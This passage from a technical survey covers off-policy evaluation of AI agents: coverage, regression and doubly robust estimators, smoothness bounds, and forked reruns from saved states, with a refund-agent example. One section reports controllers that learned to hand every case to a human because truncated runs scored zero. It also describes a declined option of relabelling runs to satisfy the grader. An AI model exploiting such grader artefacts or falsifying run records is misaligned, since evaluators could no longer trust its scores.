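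The pass rate is lower for cases than for steps, but coverage is not the only reason, because the gate also tests predictability and money. This gap is smaller than it would be if steps passed independently, because steps that fail tend to occur in the same cases. If each decision passed independently with probability 0.722, a case with five decisions would pass only about 20% of the time. A few common situations can still affect many cases. In the most recent fifth of the cases, 33 situations with an entropy between 1.5 and 2 bits made up 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases included at least one of them.

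Conversely, a coarse enough description can make any gap disappear. If we ignore the size of refund claims, the log has 720 approvals of "a claim", approving everything has a coverage of 1, and the estimate is 0.90 with no interval around it. We have no new evidence and have only assumed that large claims go as well as small ones. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) point out in *Blind-Spot Mass* that merging situations can only raise the number of examples in each, so a coarse description gives a lower limit on the blind mass of a finer one.

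Researchers classified the movements of people wearing motion sensors. When they described situations in fine detail, about 95% of the probability fell on situations with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and concluded that such sparse coverage is a general problem. The agreement between the two figures is weak evidence for that, because both depend on how finely the researchers divided a small sample, and with enough detail every situation in any log is unique.

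More detail makes hidden influences on the agent's choice less likely, but it also makes cases harder to compare. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) describes this conflict. The more an analyst knows about each case, the better those facts predict which action it received, and the fewer comparable cases remain that received a different one. For an agent with a fixed rule, the prediction is perfect once the description includes what the rule depends on. Adding the claim amount to the refund log reveals a gap that already existed.

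Future requests may also include situations that the log doesn't contain. The log's own frequencies give these situations a probability of 0. The Good–Turing method, which Pal and colleagues adapt, instead estimates their total share of requests from the situations that occurred exactly once. If 60 of 1,000 requests were the only one of their kind, about 6% of new requests should be of kinds not yet seen. This estimate assumes that new requests resemble the old ones, and it again depends on what counts as a kind.

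### Several agents acting at once

A large number of possible actions can cause the same problem as a large number of situations. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* simulates wildfires in which eight agents act together at every step. Each agent chooses one of five movements and one of four ways to fight the fire, so there are 20 possible actions per agent and 20⁸, or 25.6 billion, joint actions.

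To judge one agent's choice, we would like to know what would have happened if it had acted differently while the other seven did the same. There are 8 × 19 = 152 alternatives of this kind. If N agents each choose uniformly among K actions, the expected number of alternatives still missing after n visits to the same situation is

N × (K − 1) × (1 − 1/Kᴺ)ⁿ

For one agent with 20 actions, 100 visits leave an expected 0.1 alternatives unseen out of 19, approximately. For eight agents, a million visits to exactly the same fire leave practically all 152 alternatives unseen, and seeing half of them would take about 18 billion visits. Every action has support in both cases, but with eight agents that support is extremely thin.

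Treating the agents separately would reduce the count to 8 × 20 = 160 actions, but this assumes that an agent's action has the same effect whatever the others do. That is false in this benchmark. For instance, an aircraft can't drop water next to a ground crew, so the effect of the pilot's choice depends on where the crew moved.

### When good coverage is not enough

A log can cover every action and every underlying state of the environment and still contain too little information to evaluate a new policy, if the logging policy's choices depend on what it did earlier. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proves this, and software has checked the main proofs.

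In Jajoo's example, an agent moves for H steps along one of two lanes that look identical. At each step it can continue, go through an upper gate that puts it in lane 0, or go through a lower gate that puts it in lane 1. The probability that a run has an outcome of 1 is 1/4 if it ends in lane 0 and 3/4 if it ends in lane 1. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in whether continuing at the first step puts the agent in lane 0 or lane 1. The target policy always continues, so its expected outcome is 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in the other.

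The logging policy chooses each action with probability 1/3 at the first step. After that, it continues with probability 2/3 as long as it has never used a gate. Once it has used one, it chooses the same gate as last time with probability 2/3. Judged by action probabilities and time spent in each lane, the log covers everything well, since no action ever has a probability below 1/6 and the agent is in each lane at least a third of the time after the first step.

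But a gate erases the effect of the first step. Once the agent has gone through one, the rest of the run looks the same in both worlds, so only runs that never use a gate can tell us which world we are in. Their share is

(1/3) × (2/3)ᴴ⁻²

which is about 15% for runs of four steps and one in 22,000 for runs of 24. Jajoo calculated how many logged runs the best possible method needs to estimate the target policy's value to within 1/8, with a 90% chance of success. It needs 43 runs when H is 4 and 143,982 when H is 24. In both cases, that many runs contain about six informative ones.

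Evaluating one step at a time doesn't help here, although it worked in the coin-toss example. The logging policy's next action depends on the last gate it used as well as the lane. We could add the last gate to the description of the situation, but then "never used a gate" becomes a separate situation that the log rarely contains, so coverage is no longer good.

Jajoo built the example to be as hard as possible, so it does not show that ordinary logs are this uninformative. It does rule out a general guarantee based only on these kinds of coverage. The condition that causes the difficulty is also common, since an agent that reads its own transcript before each step has a policy that depends on its history. Seven new runs of the target policy would be enough, however long they are, so the difficulty comes from the old policy's data and not from the task.

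## Which assumptions allow an estimate for an untaken action?

The refund log shows only that the score for approving every claim is between 0.72 and 0.92. To narrow that range without running anything new, an analyst has to assume something about the large claims that the agent never approved. The usual assumptions link those claims to something in the log, such as smaller claims, other actions, or users who behave partly at random.

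To compare these assumptions, suppose the log also records each claim's amount. Of the 720 approved claims, 570 were for about $50, and the agent got 528 of them right (93%). The other 150 were for about $200, and it got 120 right (80%). Of the 200 large claims, 120 were for about $300 and 80 for about $1,000.

### Outcome regression

Outcome regression, also known as the direct method, fits a model h(x, a) that predicts the outcome of action a in situation x. The analyst works out what the target policy would do in each logged situation and averages the predictions:

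V_reg = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) h(xᵢ, a)

A reward model can estimate the value of any action, including one the agent never took, without using propensities. In *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms*, London and Joachims study policies that can use newly added actions. They show that the bias of this estimate is the model's average error over the target policy's decisions, so a model that is accurate on the logged decisions can still give a biased estimate.

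Two simple models reproduce the recorded success rates of 93% and 80% exactly. In one, the agent's success rate stays at 80% for anything above $200. In the other, it follows a straight line through the two recorded rates, extended beyond them.

| Model | Prediction for $300 claims | Prediction for $1,000 claims | Estimate for approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat above $200 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
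| Straight line | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

The log contains no evidence favoring either model. Sachdeva and colleagues add that regression models of real data are often substantially wrong even without extrapolation, because the true relationship is not linear or the data omit a relevant variable.

### The doubly robust estimator

Analysts often combine regression with reweighting. The doubly robust estimator starts from the regression estimate and adds a correction based on recorded outcomes:

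V_DR = V_reg + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − h(xᵢ, aᵢ))

rᵢ is the recorded outcome, and wᵢ is the ratio of the two policies' propensities. If the logging policy had some chance of doing everything the target policy does, the estimate is right on average when either the propensities or the regression is right, which is why it is called doubly robust.

Suppose the regression wrongly predicts 0.85 for every approved small claim and uses the straight line for large ones. Large claims contribute 0.096 to the regression estimate for approving everything, which is then 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.096 = 0.776. A prediction of 0.85 implies that 612 of the 720 approved small claims would go right, but 648 did, so the correction is (648 − 612) / 0.9 / 1,000 = 0.04. The corrected estimate is 0.816, the same as if the regression had predicted small claims correctly.

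The correction doesn't change the 0.096, because the log has no outcomes for approved large claims. London and Joachims prove more generally that, when the propensities are exact, the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the regression's error on the actions that the logging policy could not take, weighted by how often the target policy takes them. If the agent would get every large claim wrong, the estimate is too high by the full 0.096.

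Sachdeva and colleagues tested how this affects the choice of policy. They made the regression steadily worse by training it on fewer and fewer of the available input features, then used it to learn policies from logs with missing support. The policies learned with the doubly robust estimator got substantially worse, as did those learned from regression alone.

### Limiting how fast outcomes can change

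Instead of trusting one curve, an analyst can assume only that similar cases have similar outcomes. Khan and colleagues require that the average outcome μ of an action change by at most L for each unit of distance between two situations. For a situation x without support, the average outcome then lies between

maxⱼ [μ(xⱼ) − L × d(x, xⱼ)] and minⱼ [μ(xⱼ) + L × d(x, xⱼ)]

where j runs over the situations with support and d is the distance. If outcomes can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, neither can the limits.

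Suppose the agent's success rate changes by at most 0.1 per $100. The rate is 0.80 at $200, so it lies between 0.70 and 0.90 at $300. At $1,000 it could be anything from 0 to 1, so the assumption doesn't narrow the range there. Together, the large claims contribute between 0.084 and 0.188, so approving everything scores between 0.804 and 0.908. This interval is about half as wide as the worst-case interval, but it still includes the current policy's score of 0.904.

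Khan and colleagues tried this on an hour of Yahoo's randomized news log. They kept only the records that a less exploratory policy could have produced, then used them to evaluate policies that took unsupported actions for 4% to 17% of the records. Because the full log was randomized, they could compare the results with a direct estimate. Regression alone overestimated the click rates. With L set to 1, the smoothness intervals were 74% to 92% narrower than the worst-case intervals. With larger values of L, the smoothness intervals consistently overlapped the direct estimate's confidence interval.

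The analyst still has to choose a value for L, and Khan and colleagues recommend starting from the decision and working out how smooth the outcomes would have to be to justify it. If the refund company needs a score of at least 0.80, it can approve everything as long as the success rate falls by no more than about 0.13 per $100. People who know the refund system can then argue about whether that is plausible.

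Assuming whether the agent's success rate rises or falls with claim size can be more useful than assuming how fast it changes. Suppose larger claims are never easier for the agent. Its success rate on large claims is then at most 0.80, so approving everything scores between 0.72 and 0.88. This settles the comparison with the current policy, even allowing for sampling error in a log of 1,000 requests. The assumption could be false, for example if large claims usually come with an itemized invoice that makes the refund easy to calculate.

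We can measure the distance between two claims in dollars, but the text an agent reads has no such natural scale. A common solution is to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have lists that are close together. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, which proposes a simulator for evaluating agents, warns that two observations differing only by a "not" can be close on such a measure and still lead to completely different results. Outcomes would then be smooth only with an L so large that the limits are useless.

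### Borrowing from related actions

When the target policy takes an action that isn't in the log, the log may still contain similar actions. In *Off-Policy Evaluation with Deficient Support Using Side Information*, Felicioni, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues describe each action by a list of features and propose two ways to use these features.

One method assumes that each feature of an action adds a fixed amount to the outcome in a given situation. Suppose the refund company can pay customers by card or in store credit, with or without human review, but has never paid credit without review. If reviewed card payments succeed 95% of the time, unreviewed card payments 90% and reviewed credit 93%, the method predicts 0.93 + 0.90 − 0.95 = 0.88 for unreviewed credit. The log has to contain every feature, though not every combination. The method fails if the combination causes a problem that neither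 feature causes separately, such as when reviewers have been fixing a fault in the credit system.

The other assumption is that an untaken action's average outcome is a weighted mixture of the outcomes of supported actions in the same situation, with weights that add up to 1. This can work well when a shop adds one more jacket to a catalog of jackets. It can fail for large refund claims, where human review is the only supported action and so must have a weight of 1. The method then predicts that the agent would do exactly as well as the reviewers, at 90%, which assumes the answer to the question the company is asking.

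Felicioni and colleagues also derive limits on the error when these assumptions are false. Part of the error shrinks as the log grows, but the part caused by a false assumption does not.

### Restricting the target policy

The analyst can avoid guessing by changing the policy. In the simplest version, which Sachdeva and colleagues call action restriction, the new policy gives zero probability to every unsupported action and scales up the probabilities of the others. A policy that would approve large claims 70% of the time would then send all of them to a human. A policy that always approves them has no other action to scale up, so the company has to choose a fallback. Falling back on human review gives the same policy as Li's repair, with a score of 0.90.

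Action restriction can take a lot of computation, because the software has to work out, for every new request, which actions the old policy could have taken. After several rounds of updates, it may have to check the whole series of old policies.

A looser version limits how often the new policy may choose unsupported actions. If the new policy approves a random quarter of large claims, 5% of its decisions are unsupported, and those decisions can change its score by at most 0.05. In Sachdeva and colleagues' experiments, this version and the doubly robust estimator produced good policies on both datasets. Full action restriction did poorly and gained the least from additional data, probably because it often ruled out the best action.

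### Logs without randomness

A log from a policy that never acts at random can still contain useful comparisons near the policy's decision boundaries. The refund company's fixed rule treats a $199 claim differently from a $201 claim, although the two are much alike. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-Generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) uses such comparisons to build an estimator. For each case, the method calculates how often the logging policy would choose each action in a small neighborhood around that case. Where two actions occur in the same neighborhood, it estimates the difference between their outcomes.

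An estimate close to the boundary requires only that each action's average outcome not jump there. That would be enough to evaluate raising the limit from $200 to $210, provided that customers who know about the limit don't adjust their claims to stay under it. To evaluate approving everything, Narita and colleagues must assume that the difference between the two actions is the same everywhere. If reviewers get 92% of claims near $200 right and the agent gets 80%, the agent is 12 points worse. Reviewers get 90% of all large claims right, so applying the same gap gives the agent 78% and the policy a score of 0.876. This assumption is much stronger than the first, because a $1,000 claim may have little in common with a $200 one.

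Users can supply randomness that the policy lacks. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, consider websites that show a ranked list of items. The old system always shows a given user the same list, but the user might click any item on it. Their estimator replaces the ratio of the policies' propensities with a ratio of click probabilities:

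V = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ [p(click on a | xᵢ, π) / p(click on a | xᵢ, π₀)] × rᵢ(a)

Here rᵢ(a) is the value that follows a click on item a, such as the purchase amount, or 0 if the user did not click. In one of their examples, a user has a 20% chance of clicking an item under the old policy and a 48% chance under the new one, which often places it higher. Any amount the user spends after clicking it is therefore weighted by 0.48 / 0.20 = 2.4.

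The estimate is right on average under two conditions. First, any item that users might click under the new policy must have had some chance of a click under the old one. Second, what users do on average after clicking an item must not depend on the rest of the list. A shopper who buys one kettle only because the others on the page were expensive violates the second condition.

The click probabilities usually have to come from a model. If a user has only ever seen an item in third place, the log doesn't show how often that user would click it in first place, so the method still extrapolates. The extrapolation concerns clicks, which are plentiful, and errors matter only if they change the ratio. In simulations, Tanaka and colleagues found that learned click probabilities worked nearly as well as the true ones, and that the method had much less bias than older estimators.

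Those simulations had six items and six places, so every item was always on the page. A test based on data from the video app Kuaishou had ten items for six places. The new method still beat the older ones, but its bias was noticeable because the new policy could show items that the old one never did. The method has no obvious counterpart for refund claims, since customers don't choose between approval and review.

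### Advertising without recorded propensities

In a large advertising system, auctions, filters and business rules all affect which ad a user sees, and nobody records the overall probability of showing that ad. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) therefore rely on outcome regression in *Beyond IPS*, a paper from Meta, and try to make the regression accurate for the ads that candidate policies would choose. They run each candidate on the logged users to see which ads it chooses. A classifier then learns to guess whether a user-ad pair came from the old system or from one of the candidates. The ratio of its two probabilities shows how much more often a candidate would produce that pair, and the regression gives more weight to logged pairs that the candidates favor.

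The weights can't help with pairs that the old system almost never produced. Malmir and colleagues call the share of such pairs the *cold-start mass*. They prove that, with high probability, the error for each candidate is at most the sum of three parts:

- the regression's error on pairs that the log covers;
- the cold-start mass, multiplied by the highest possible outcome;
- an allowance for the limited number of users in the evaluation.

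With enough data and a good enough model, the first and last parts disappear, but the cold-start mass remains. A company picking the best of several candidates should therefore trust the offline choice only if twice the largest cold-start mass is no more than the loss it can accept, with outcomes measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, it should run a live test.

Malmir and colleagues simulated 350 such choices, each with up to six candidates and 70,000 logged ad views.

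| Overlap with the old system | Average cold-start mass | Best policy found, plain regression | Best policy found, weighted regression | Best policy found, weighted and doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43% | 67% | 81% | 90% |
| Medium | 25% | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| High | 12% | 96% | 98% | 99% |

The results are much better than the rule guarantees. With a cold-start mass of 12%, the rule guarantees only a loss below 0.24, but the average loss from weighted regression in those trials rounded to 0.0000. Most ads have click rates of a few percent, so a company that followed the rule strictly could almost never skip a live test.

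Choosing the best policy was harder on real traffic. Five candidate policies had each served a share of users, so their true click rates were known. Weighted regression found the best one in 40% of 50 random subsamples and plain regression in 36%, compared with 20% for a random guess. Adding the doubly robust correction raised the figure to 44%. The candidates were nearly tied. Weighted regression put its top choice only 0.15% ahead of the runner-up on average, and the order of the two reversed in 24 of the 50 subsamples. Malmir and colleagues conclude that this choice should be made with a live test.

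### Propensities rebuilt after the fact

Logs from language-model agents often lack propensities too. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) estimates them for an agent that advised people on sleep, exercise and other health data. Seven students used the agent over several days and rated 280 of its replies. Ozolcer and Bae reduced each reply to two choices: which tool to use, if any, and whether to be concise or detailed. They trained classifiers to predict these choices from the conversation and the user's characteristics, and treated the predicted probabilities as propensities.

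Calibration error is the average gap between a predicted probability and how often the event happened. The measured error was 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tools. A gap of 0.157 can matter a lot when the weight is calculated by dividing by the probability. If the classifier gives a tool a probability of 0.30, the weight for a policy that always uses it is 3.3. If the true probability is 0.143, the weight should be 7.0, and if it is 0.457, the weight should be 2.2.

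Always using a tool had the highest estimated total score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one, though the intervals overlapped. Despite its higher average, always using a tool appeared to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, whose estimated satisfaction was much lower under that policy. This is a good reason to look at subgroups, but with seven people in four groups, it is weak evidence about any particular group.

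Ozolcer and Bae treat each reply as a separate decision and do not claim an unbiased estimate of a policy's value over a long conversation. A policy that uses tools constantly would change what users say next, and weighting single replies does not account for that change.

Rebuilt propensities can also hide missing support. A classifier trained on the refund log might assign a probability of 0.02 to approving a large claim, because such models seldom predict exactly 0. The action would seem to have support even though a fixed rule forbids it. The average weight would still be about 0.8 instead of 1, so that check is still worth running.

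### Learned world models

When an agent takes many steps, an analyst can try to simulate the environment by predicting its response to each of the new agent's actions. The diffusion world model mentioned earlier does this with a type of model best known for generating images, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a plausible result remains.

An encoder turns each logged observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers. The diffusion model learns to produce the next list from the history and the agent's latest action. A translator converts that list into input for the new agent's language model, and the agent picks its next action. Other parts of the system predict the reward and whether the run has ended. The estimate is the average predicted reward over many simulated runs.

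The system also steers simulated observations towards ones that fit the new agent's likely next actions. This is strange for a simulator, since a real web page doesn't depend on which agent clicked the link, but it does seem to help with ranking. Without it, the rank correlation on a simulated shopping site fell from 0.90 to 0.30 in a single trial.

A rank correlation of 1 means the simulator puts the policies in exactly the right order, and 0 means no relationship. Across six tests on four benchmarks, the diffusion model averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0.67 to 0.90. The best older method, a form of self-normalized weighting, averaged 0.48. Weighting whole runs was unlikely to work well because the probability ratios spanned up to 30 orders of magnitude.

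The tests were small, however, and five of the six ranked only five policies each. The worst correlation among those five tests had a 95% interval from −0.91 to 1.00. The five policies were versions of one agent that took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Agents usually get worse as they act more randomly, so one could probably guess most of the order without a simulator. The sixth test is more informative because it mixed versions of two agents. Its correlation was 0.81, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.00.

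The paper tests whether the predicted order is right, not whether the predicted scores are accurate. It also notes that the tests don't cover agents whose behavior falls completely outside the log. A company could reasonably use such a model to decide which of ten prompts to try first, but these results would not justify telling a customer that the new agent will succeed 85% of the time.

### What a check on covered branches can establish

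The refund log now has six different answers to the same question.

| Assumption about approved large claims | Score for approving everything |
|---|---|
| Success stays at 80% above $200 | 0.88 |
| Success keeps falling in a straight line | 0.82 |
| Success changes by at most 0.1 per $100 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Larger claims are never easier | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| The agent does as well as human reviewers | 0.90 |
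| The agent's gap to reviewers is the same as at $200 | 0.88 |

All six assumptions are consistent with every row of the log. Only the fourth allows for the worst case, 0.72, and none allows for the best case, 0.92. By the two-worlds argument, no check that uses only the log can rule out either case.

A check can still expose a bad assumption. Comparing predictions with outcomes left out of the training data reveals a poor regression. A smoothness limit is wrong if outcomes in covered cases change faster than it allows, but detecting this may take a lot of data. When Khan and colleagues tested their method on a yeast dataset, a limit of L = 2 was compatible with every sample of 4,000 records but with only about 11% of samples of 10,000. They stress that the fastest change among covered cases gives only a lower bound on L, because outcomes may change much faster elsewhere.

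London and Joachims separate the part of a regression's error that an analyst can estimate from the part the analyst has to make an assumption about. One term in their error bound measures how much more the predictions of two models of the same type can differ on the target policy's decisions than on the logged ones. An analyst can estimate this without new outcomes. For example, the flat and straight-line models agree on the approved small claims, but their estimates for approving everything differ by 0.064. Another term is the error of the best single model on both sets of decisions. Calculating it would require the missing outcomes, so the analyst has to assume that some model of the chosen type fits both sets.

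A tougher check is to hide part of the covered data and predict it. A model trained only on the $50 claims would probably predict a success rate of about 93% for the $200 claims, when the real rate was 80%. That error would be a good reason to distrust the same model at $1,000. An accurate prediction would be mildly encouraging, but the model would still have to extrapolate further, from $200 to $1,000.

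Better evidence for smoothness may come from outside the log. An engineer could read the refund calculator's code to see whether it treats amounts above $200 differently. If the same few lines handle every amount, a sudden failure at $201 is much less likely, which no replay could have shown.

### Choosing what to test next

These estimates are most useful when a mistake would only waste a test. Companies can run only so many live tests, and Malmir and colleagues describe using offline evaluation to choose which candidates to test. The diffusion world model's paper similarly suggests ranking agents offline, then using a small number of real runs to test the best ones or those that are hardest to tell apart.

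Picking the policy with the highest estimate favors policies whose value the model overestimates. Malmir and colleagues show that the loss from picking the wrong policy can be up to twice the largest error among the estimates. A policy that ranks high mainly because of unsupported actions is therefore better tested before it is released.

A test would be most informative where the models disagree most. The flat and straight-line models' estimates differ by only 0.08 on $300 claims, so it would take hundreds of approvals to tell the models apart there. On $1,000 claims, the estimates differ by 0.67. For ten of those claims approved in a test copy of the payment system, one model predicts about eight correct refunds and the other about one.

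## What does running the other action from a saved state show?

The refund company can test how its agent would handle large claims by loading an old claim into a test copy of the payment system, making the agent approve it, and comparing the agent's refund with the correct amount. Suppose it does this for 100 of the 200 large claims, chosen at random, and the agent gets 70 right. The estimate for approving everything is then 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86. The 95% margin of error from the new runs is about 0.02, so the company can conclude, as it could not from the log alone, that approving everything is worse than its current policy, which scores 0.904.

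Those 100 outcomes are new data from an experiment. The log only supplied the starting points.

The result is easy to interpret because each claim involves a single decision. In a longer run, some policy has to choose the actions that follow the changed one. The result then depends on that policy, which other actions the experimenter tried, and the number of repeats.

### What a forked run estimates

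In a forked run, the experimenter restores a saved state, forces one action, lets a fixed policy (usually the same agent) finish the run, and grades the result. The experimenter repeats this many times for each action of interest, with fresh random draws.

If π is the policy that finishes the run, the average outcome over many repeats estimates

Q(x, a) = E[outcome | start in state x, force action a, then follow π]

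The difference between Q for two actions is the average effect of taking one instead of the other at that point.

Running the other action from a saved state is reliable only if the state is restored correctly. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such forked runs to train coding agents. They call an environment forkable if any fixed sequence of actions, up to a given length, produces the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original. They trained only on the 3,472 tasks that passed a filter of three reruns.

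The experimenter should also rerun the recorded action, as *ReplayRCA* does with its placebo, instead of using its recorded outcome. This matters most when the experimenter has selected failed runs, because some of them failed partly through bad luck. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, tried other actions at chosen steps in 30 failed runs. At the steps that a judge model had scored lowest, the chosen alternatives succeeded 10.4% of the time. The original actions succeeded in 5.4% of reruns from the same steps, so the gain was 5.0 points, with an interval that just included zero. Comparing the alternatives with the recorded failures would have overstated the gain as 10.4 points.

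### Compared with which alternatives?

How good an action looks depends on what it is compared with. An action that succeeds 60% of the time is 30 points better than one that succeeds 30% of the time and 30 points worse than one that succeeds 90% of the time. Zhang compares each recorded action with the average of four others. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, draw the alternative at random from the actions available at that point, without looking at the action the agent chose. If the alternative depended on the agent's action, a bad decision could look good because it was compared with an even worse one.

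Li and colleagues' training method skips steps where the agent is nearly certain what to do, which makes sense for training because the agent would almost never take an alternative. An auditor may want to examine those steps. The refund agent, for example, is certain to send large claims to a human, and the company wants to test what happens if it approves them instead. A forked run can force an action even if the log has no case of the agent taking it in that situation.

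### One run of each action

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) forked runs at 1,036 decision points in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where an agent talks to a user and calls tools. They grouped actions into four kinds: asking the user, looking something up, making a change that can be undone, and making one that can't. At each point, they made one copy of the state for each kind of action available and restricted the agent's next turn in that copy to that kind. The agent chose the wording or the tool call itself, then finished the run without restrictions.

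This produced 3,115 outcomes, or about three per decision point. Each one combined task success with penalties for interaction cost and for irreversible actions taken without permission.

Liu and colleagues ran each action once, at temperature 0. They did the whole process three times, changing only the random seed. The best action changed at 345 (48%) of the 725 decision points that the rounds had in common.

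Running each action once is an unreliable way to tell which is better. Suppose one action succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. If we run each once, half the time both will succeed or both will fail. Only the better action will succeed 30% of the time, and only the worse one 20%, so when the results differ, they will favor the worse action 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, we would need nearly 400 runs of each action.

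The data are more reliable when pooled. In all three rounds, the same kind of action was the best single one to use everywhere. Liu and colleagues had also trained a controller to choose between actions, and it beat that fixed choice by similarly small margins of 0.009, 0.010 and 0.013. However, it showed no advantage on 89 families of tasks that they had kept out of its development.

Picking the best result afterwards exaggerates what a choice of action can achieve. On those 89 families, taking the best of four forced first actions for each task raised the score by 0.124. But taking the best of four runs of the unchanged agent also raised it, by 0.036, even though those runs differed only by chance.

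### The policy that finishes the run

Each outcome in the ToolSandbox data describes one forced turn followed by the agent's usual behavior, not the effect of overriding the agent repeatedly. When the trained controller kept control throughout, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the benchmark's score by 0.071. Liu and colleagues then made it return control to the agent permanently once it had proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. With this change, it intervened at 23% of decision points and the score rose by 0.034, although the interval across task families ran from −0.019 to 0.080.

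No one could have predicted the first result from the forked runs, because none of them contained repeated overrides. A team that plans to change an agent's behavior at every step has to let the changed agent finish the runs.

A forked run's score can depend as much on how the run ends as on who finishes it. Liu and colleagues also tried τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated retail and airline customers. To save computation, they stopped each forked run after a fixed number of turns, but the benchmark's grader gives 0 to any run cut off early. Handing the customer to a human was the only action that ended a run by itself, so only runs that took it could score above 0. Controllers trained on these scores chose the handoff at all 6,771 decisions in the test.

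Liu and colleagues traced the pattern to their own cut-off and drew no conclusion about the controller, though someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that this agent should always call a human. They also refused to relabel the runs as ones the agent had chosen to end, which would have met the grader's requirement by falsifying the record. They suggest either letting every run finish or checking the database directly and reporting partial credit.

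### Sixteen runs of each action, twice

Zhang's main experiment tests whether more repeats solve the problem. It uses ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and an agent built on a small open model. Zhang used four steps from each of 43 runs, or 172 steps in total. At each step, the agent finished the run 16 times after the recorded action and 16 times after each of four alternatives. Zhang then did all of this again with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations (172 × 5 × 16 × 2).

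For each step, Zhang subtracted the average success rate of the four alternatives from that of the recorded action. If the two sets of runs measure something real, these differences should be roughly similar in both. The table compares the second set with the first at various sizes. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and a Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks.

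| Runs of each action in the first set | Pearson | Spearman | Average gap between the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

With more runs, the sets agree much better about the size of the differences but only slightly better about their order. This is probably because most of the differences are small. The few large ones show up in both sets and raise the Pearson correlation, while the order of the rest is mostly due to chance. Even with 16 runs, the estimated success rate of an action that works 10% of the time has a standard error of 0.075.

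Zhang also calculated an interval for each difference. Only three of the 172 intervals excluded zero in the second set, and one did in the first. So for almost every step, 80 continuations could not show whether the recorded action was better or worse than the average alternative.

Steps within the same run were easier to put in order. The two sets agreed on the order of 103 of the 150 untied pairs (69%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Another 108 pairs were tied in at least one set.

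These noisy measurements still helped to find better actions in failed runs. Zhang took the step where the agent had been least confident, used the first set to pick the alternative with the most successes, and used the second set to test it. The alternative succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than a rerun of the original action, with an interval from 0.6 to 20.6. The separate test set was needed because the highest of four noisy counts usually overstates how often that action succeeds.

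It is less clear that the agent's low confidence identified good steps for intervening. Zhang also applied the same rule at randomly chosen steps, and intervening at low-confidence steps did only 3.3 points better, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Someone who made only the first comparison might have attributed the gain to the confidence score, when it came mainly from trying four alternatives.

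### Forking only some decisions

Zhang ran 27,520 continuations from 172 steps of a small agent. This took about 640,000 model calls and 28 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so most teams could not fork every decision they log.

Meng and colleagues therefore combine a prediction with random checks. A model first predicts the effect d of each decision. The software then forks the decision with a known probability q. If it does, it runs the agent's action and an alternative, observes the difference D between their outcomes, and uses the estimate

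d + (D − d) / q

If it doesn't, the estimate stays at d. This resembles the doubly robust estimator, but the experimenter sets the probabilities and keeps them above zero, so every eligible decision has some chance of a real test.

Suppose the model predicts an effect of 0.2 when the true average effect is 0.5, and the software forks a quarter of such decisions. The forked decisions get an average estimate of 0.2 + 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.4, and the others get 0.2. The overall average is 0.25 × 1.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is correct. But an individual estimate can be larger than any possible effect. For example, a forked decision where D is 1 gets an estimate of 0.2 + 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.4.

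Meng and colleagues tested the method in a small artificial environment where they could calculate every effect exactly. The correction reduced the typical error from 0.116 for the predictions alone to 0.067.

Even single noisy forks can be useful for training, because their errors partly cancel over thousands of updates. Li and colleagues compared training with forked runs to ordinary training for the same time on the same hardware. The agent trained with forked runs solved 41.7% of a set of real software problems, and the agent with ordinary training solved 36.7%.

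### Restarting a failed run from each step

A person debugging a failed run usually wants to know where it went wrong. To study this, Shen and colleagues restarted a coding agent from successive steps of its own failed run, with fresh random draws, and measured how often it then succeeded. If the success rate is V(t − 1) before step t and V(t) after it, the step lowered the agent's chance of success by V(t − 1) − V(t). This compares the recorded action with what the agent usually does at that point, so nobody has to choose alternative actions and force the agent to take them.

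They ran the agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. On most tasks it nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, so they took their failed runs from the 21 tasks with two to six successes. They measured 47 failed runs, using an average of 331 continuations for each. The software first ran eight continuations at regularly spaced steps to get a rough curve of the success rate, then ran more where the rate seemed to fall.

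In one run, the agent had to fix a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. When restarted from the state after step 5, it succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts. At step 6, it ran a harmless file search because it had wrongly decided that the fault lay in a different part of the code. When restarted after that step, it succeeded in none of 32 attempts. Shen and colleagues had four language models identify the first mistake in the run. Three chose step 17, where the agent stated its wrong diagnosis, and the fourth chose step 49, a test run that passed.

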